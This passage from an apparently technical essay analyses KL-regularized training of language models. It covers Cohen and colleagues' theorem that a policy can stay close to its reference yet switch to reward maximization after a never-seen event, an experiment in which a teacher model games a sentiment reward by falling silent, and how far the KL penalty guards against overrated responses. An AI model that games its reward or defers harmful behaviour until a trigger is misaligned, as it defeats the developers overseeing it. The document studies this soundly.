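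The paper's main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian predictor that considers every computable explanation of its data and favours short ones. One explanation is that the demonstrators behave normally until some event that has never happened, and then start maximizing a given reward. Past data provide no evidence against this explanation, so the predictor still gives it a probability that depends on how short its description is. A policy that waits for the event and then maximizes the reward incurs a one-off KL penalty for the switch and very little afterwards. If the reward and the event are both simple, the total penalty can be small even if the demonstrators would strongly object to the behaviour.

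More training data helps only slowly, because it rules out switches at events that have already happened, but simple new events remain. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

Their experiment shows a similar switch in an actual language model. The model plays a teacher in a written conversation, and its reward is a sentiment classifier's score of how positive the student's replies are. Mixtral's base model is both the reference policy and the student. Each episode lasts 256 tokens, and training puts a hard limit of 10 or 20 nats on the KL divergence over the whole episode.

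With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the episode. It used most of this budget early on. Once the conversation was silent, the reference model also predicted more silence, so continuing it added little KL. With 10 nats, the teacher did this only part of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo rated the untrained teacher better in 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat version and 89% with the 20-nat version.

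With a budget of 10 nats, a policy can always do something that the reference does once in e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000 attempts. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing, so the reference, which imitates people, probably makes silence much more likely than it is among them. They also found that longer episodes with the same total budget had at least as large a share of empty replies. The average divergence per token was lower in those episodes, so behaviour can change completely even when per-token divergence is low.

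The experiment supports only part of the theory. The theorem's argument requires behaviour that is simple because it is optimal. Silence was simple and well rewarded, but it was simple for other reasons. The reward was also crude, and no developer would want to maximize it. The experiment does show that a policy with a low KL divergence from a predictive model can behave in ways that the model's training data would rarely contain.

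Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference policy, which gives each action the lowest probability that any of several plausible models of the demonstrators assigns to it. These probabilities sum to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a human for help. If one of the models is accurate, a policy's divergence from the cautious reference is at least as large as its divergence from the demonstrators, so limiting the first also limits the second. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good version of this reference for large language models.

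### How large a KL budget the data can support

A larger KL budget lets training rely on rarer responses, and a reward model needs enough data to rank these correctly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, study how the two should grow together. In their model, true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the reward model learns from M pairwise comparisons, and K is the KL budget in nats. The gain in true reward is at most

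σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. In this model, doubling the number of comparisons justifies about 0.7 extra nats, and even 500 times as many justifies only about 6.2.

Their experiments used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of that model's preferences. They compared best-of-N selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of N responses, with an exponential tilt computed by reweighting a pool of 8,192 sampled responses per prompt. For each proxy, they recorded the highest true reward that either method reached.

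Best-of-N and tilting gave nearly identical results. With the smallest model, a constant plus a multiple of √log M explained 99.2% of the variation between proxies for best-of-N and 99.1% for tilting. With the largest model, it explained 97.2% and 97.0%. The exact shape is less certain, because log M without the square root fitted almost as well, and slightly better with noisy preferences on the smallest model.

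The similarity is plausible because both methods favour the top of the same distribution. In the stylized case, choosing the best of about 3,100 reference responses would produce a bad one as often as the tilt does at β = 0.1. The methods differ when scores are heavy-tailed, because the tilt has no finite Z, while Zhang and colleagues prove that the mean score of the best of N responses grows only as a power of log N for the tails they consider.

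Aouad and colleagues' experiments provide little evidence about the rarest errors. Each pool has only 8,192 responses, so it would almost never contain an overrated response with probability one in a million. The experiments also use the true reward to find the best N, so the results show what is achievable when N is chosen well. A developer who sees only the proxy may choose an N that is too small or too large.

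### The penalty as an imaginary adversary

*An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* gives a more reassuring interpretation of the KL penalty. The agent chooses a policy, and then an imaginary adversary lowers the rewards of its responses, subject to an exponential penalty. Maximizing reward minus KL divergence is equivalent to preparing for this adversary. In *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022) turn the adversary's penalty into a limit on which reward changes it can make, so we can check whether a given error falls within that limit.

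The limit follows from a result derived earlier. For any reward function, no policy's penalized objective exceeds β log Z. Let Δ(y) be the amount by which the judge overrates response y, and apply the result with Δ in place of the reward:

E_π[Δ] − β KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ β log E_ref[exp(Δ/β)].

The true mean reward is E_π[r − Δ]. Rearranging gives

true mean reward ≥ J(π) − c, with c = β log E_ref[exp(Δ/β)].

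If E_ref[exp(Δ/β)] ≤ 1, then c is at most zero, and the policy's true mean reward is at least its penalized objective computed with the judge's reward. The errors Δ that satisfy this condition form the robust set of Brekelmans and colleagues. This set is the same for every policy and shrinks as β falls.

The errors in the stylized case are far outside it. The judge scores bad responses 1 when their true value is −1, so Δ is 2 for them and 0 for the rest. At β = 0.1,

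E_ref[exp(Δ/β)] = 0.999 + 0.001 × e²⁰ ≈ 485,000.

This makes c about 1.31. The penalized objective is 0.314, so the bound guarantees only a true mean reward of at least −0.996. The actual value is −0.957, and the lowest possible value is −1.

The adversary's best move against π* also shows how little protection the penalty gives. It changes every response's reward to V*, the constant penalized return found earlier. The penalty therefore protects against bad responses being worth 0.314 instead of 1, but they are actually worth −1.

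The set allows the judge to overrate some responses, even slightly, only if it underrates others enough to compensate. At β = 0.1, for example, it could overrate 0.1% of responses by 0.5 if it underrated all the others by at least 0.016. However much it underrates the others, it can overrate a response with reference probability p by at most β log(1/p), which is 0.69 for p = 0.001 at the same β. This limit is higher for rarer responses because making them common incurs a larger KL penalty.

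Heavy-tailed overrating is always outside the set because E_ref[exp(Δ/β)] is infinite for every β. An independent normal error with mean zero and standard deviation s is also outside the set, but its c is only s²/(2β), the same amount that the pessimistic rule deducts for an uncertain score.

We can't calculate Δ for Cohen and colleagues' silent teacher because there is no agreed true reward to compare with the sentiment score. The ceiling still shows why it matters if the reference imitates people poorly. Suppose people would choose silence with probability e⁻⁴⁰, but the reference gives it probability e⁻²⁰. The largest overrating that the set can include is then 20β if we regularize toward the reference, compared with 40β if we regularized toward people's actual behavior.

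The adversarial interpretation is therefore correct, but it guarantees good results only for a particular set of errors. Most errors concentrated on rare, overrated responses are outside that set.

### Does "risk-seeking" describe the failure?

V* and c, which a developer can calculate from the reference policy, are Dora's certainty equivalents for the judge's score and the judge's error. In the stylized case, she values a 0.1% chance of winning 2 as much as a certain 1.31, and the error weakens the guarantee on true reward by that same 1.31. A developer who knows roughly how large and how frequent the errors are could use this calculation to choose β.

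The label is a misleading explanation of the policy's behavior. Under the judge's scores, both kinds of response have a penalized return of 0.314, so a buyer who trusts the judge chooses this policy whether cautious or risk-neutral. Removing the penalty would leave a risk-neutral objective and raise the share of bad responses from 96% to 100%. The policy fails because the judge's score is wrong. It takes no gamble on that score, which is fixed for each response.

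Treating β as a risk setting is also unreliable. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 cuts bad responses from 96% to 13% in the stylized case but makes wrong answers far more common in the pass/fail example, where the scores are correct. Which value is safer depends on whether the highest scores are accurate, and a developer can find that out only by checking some of the responses that received them.
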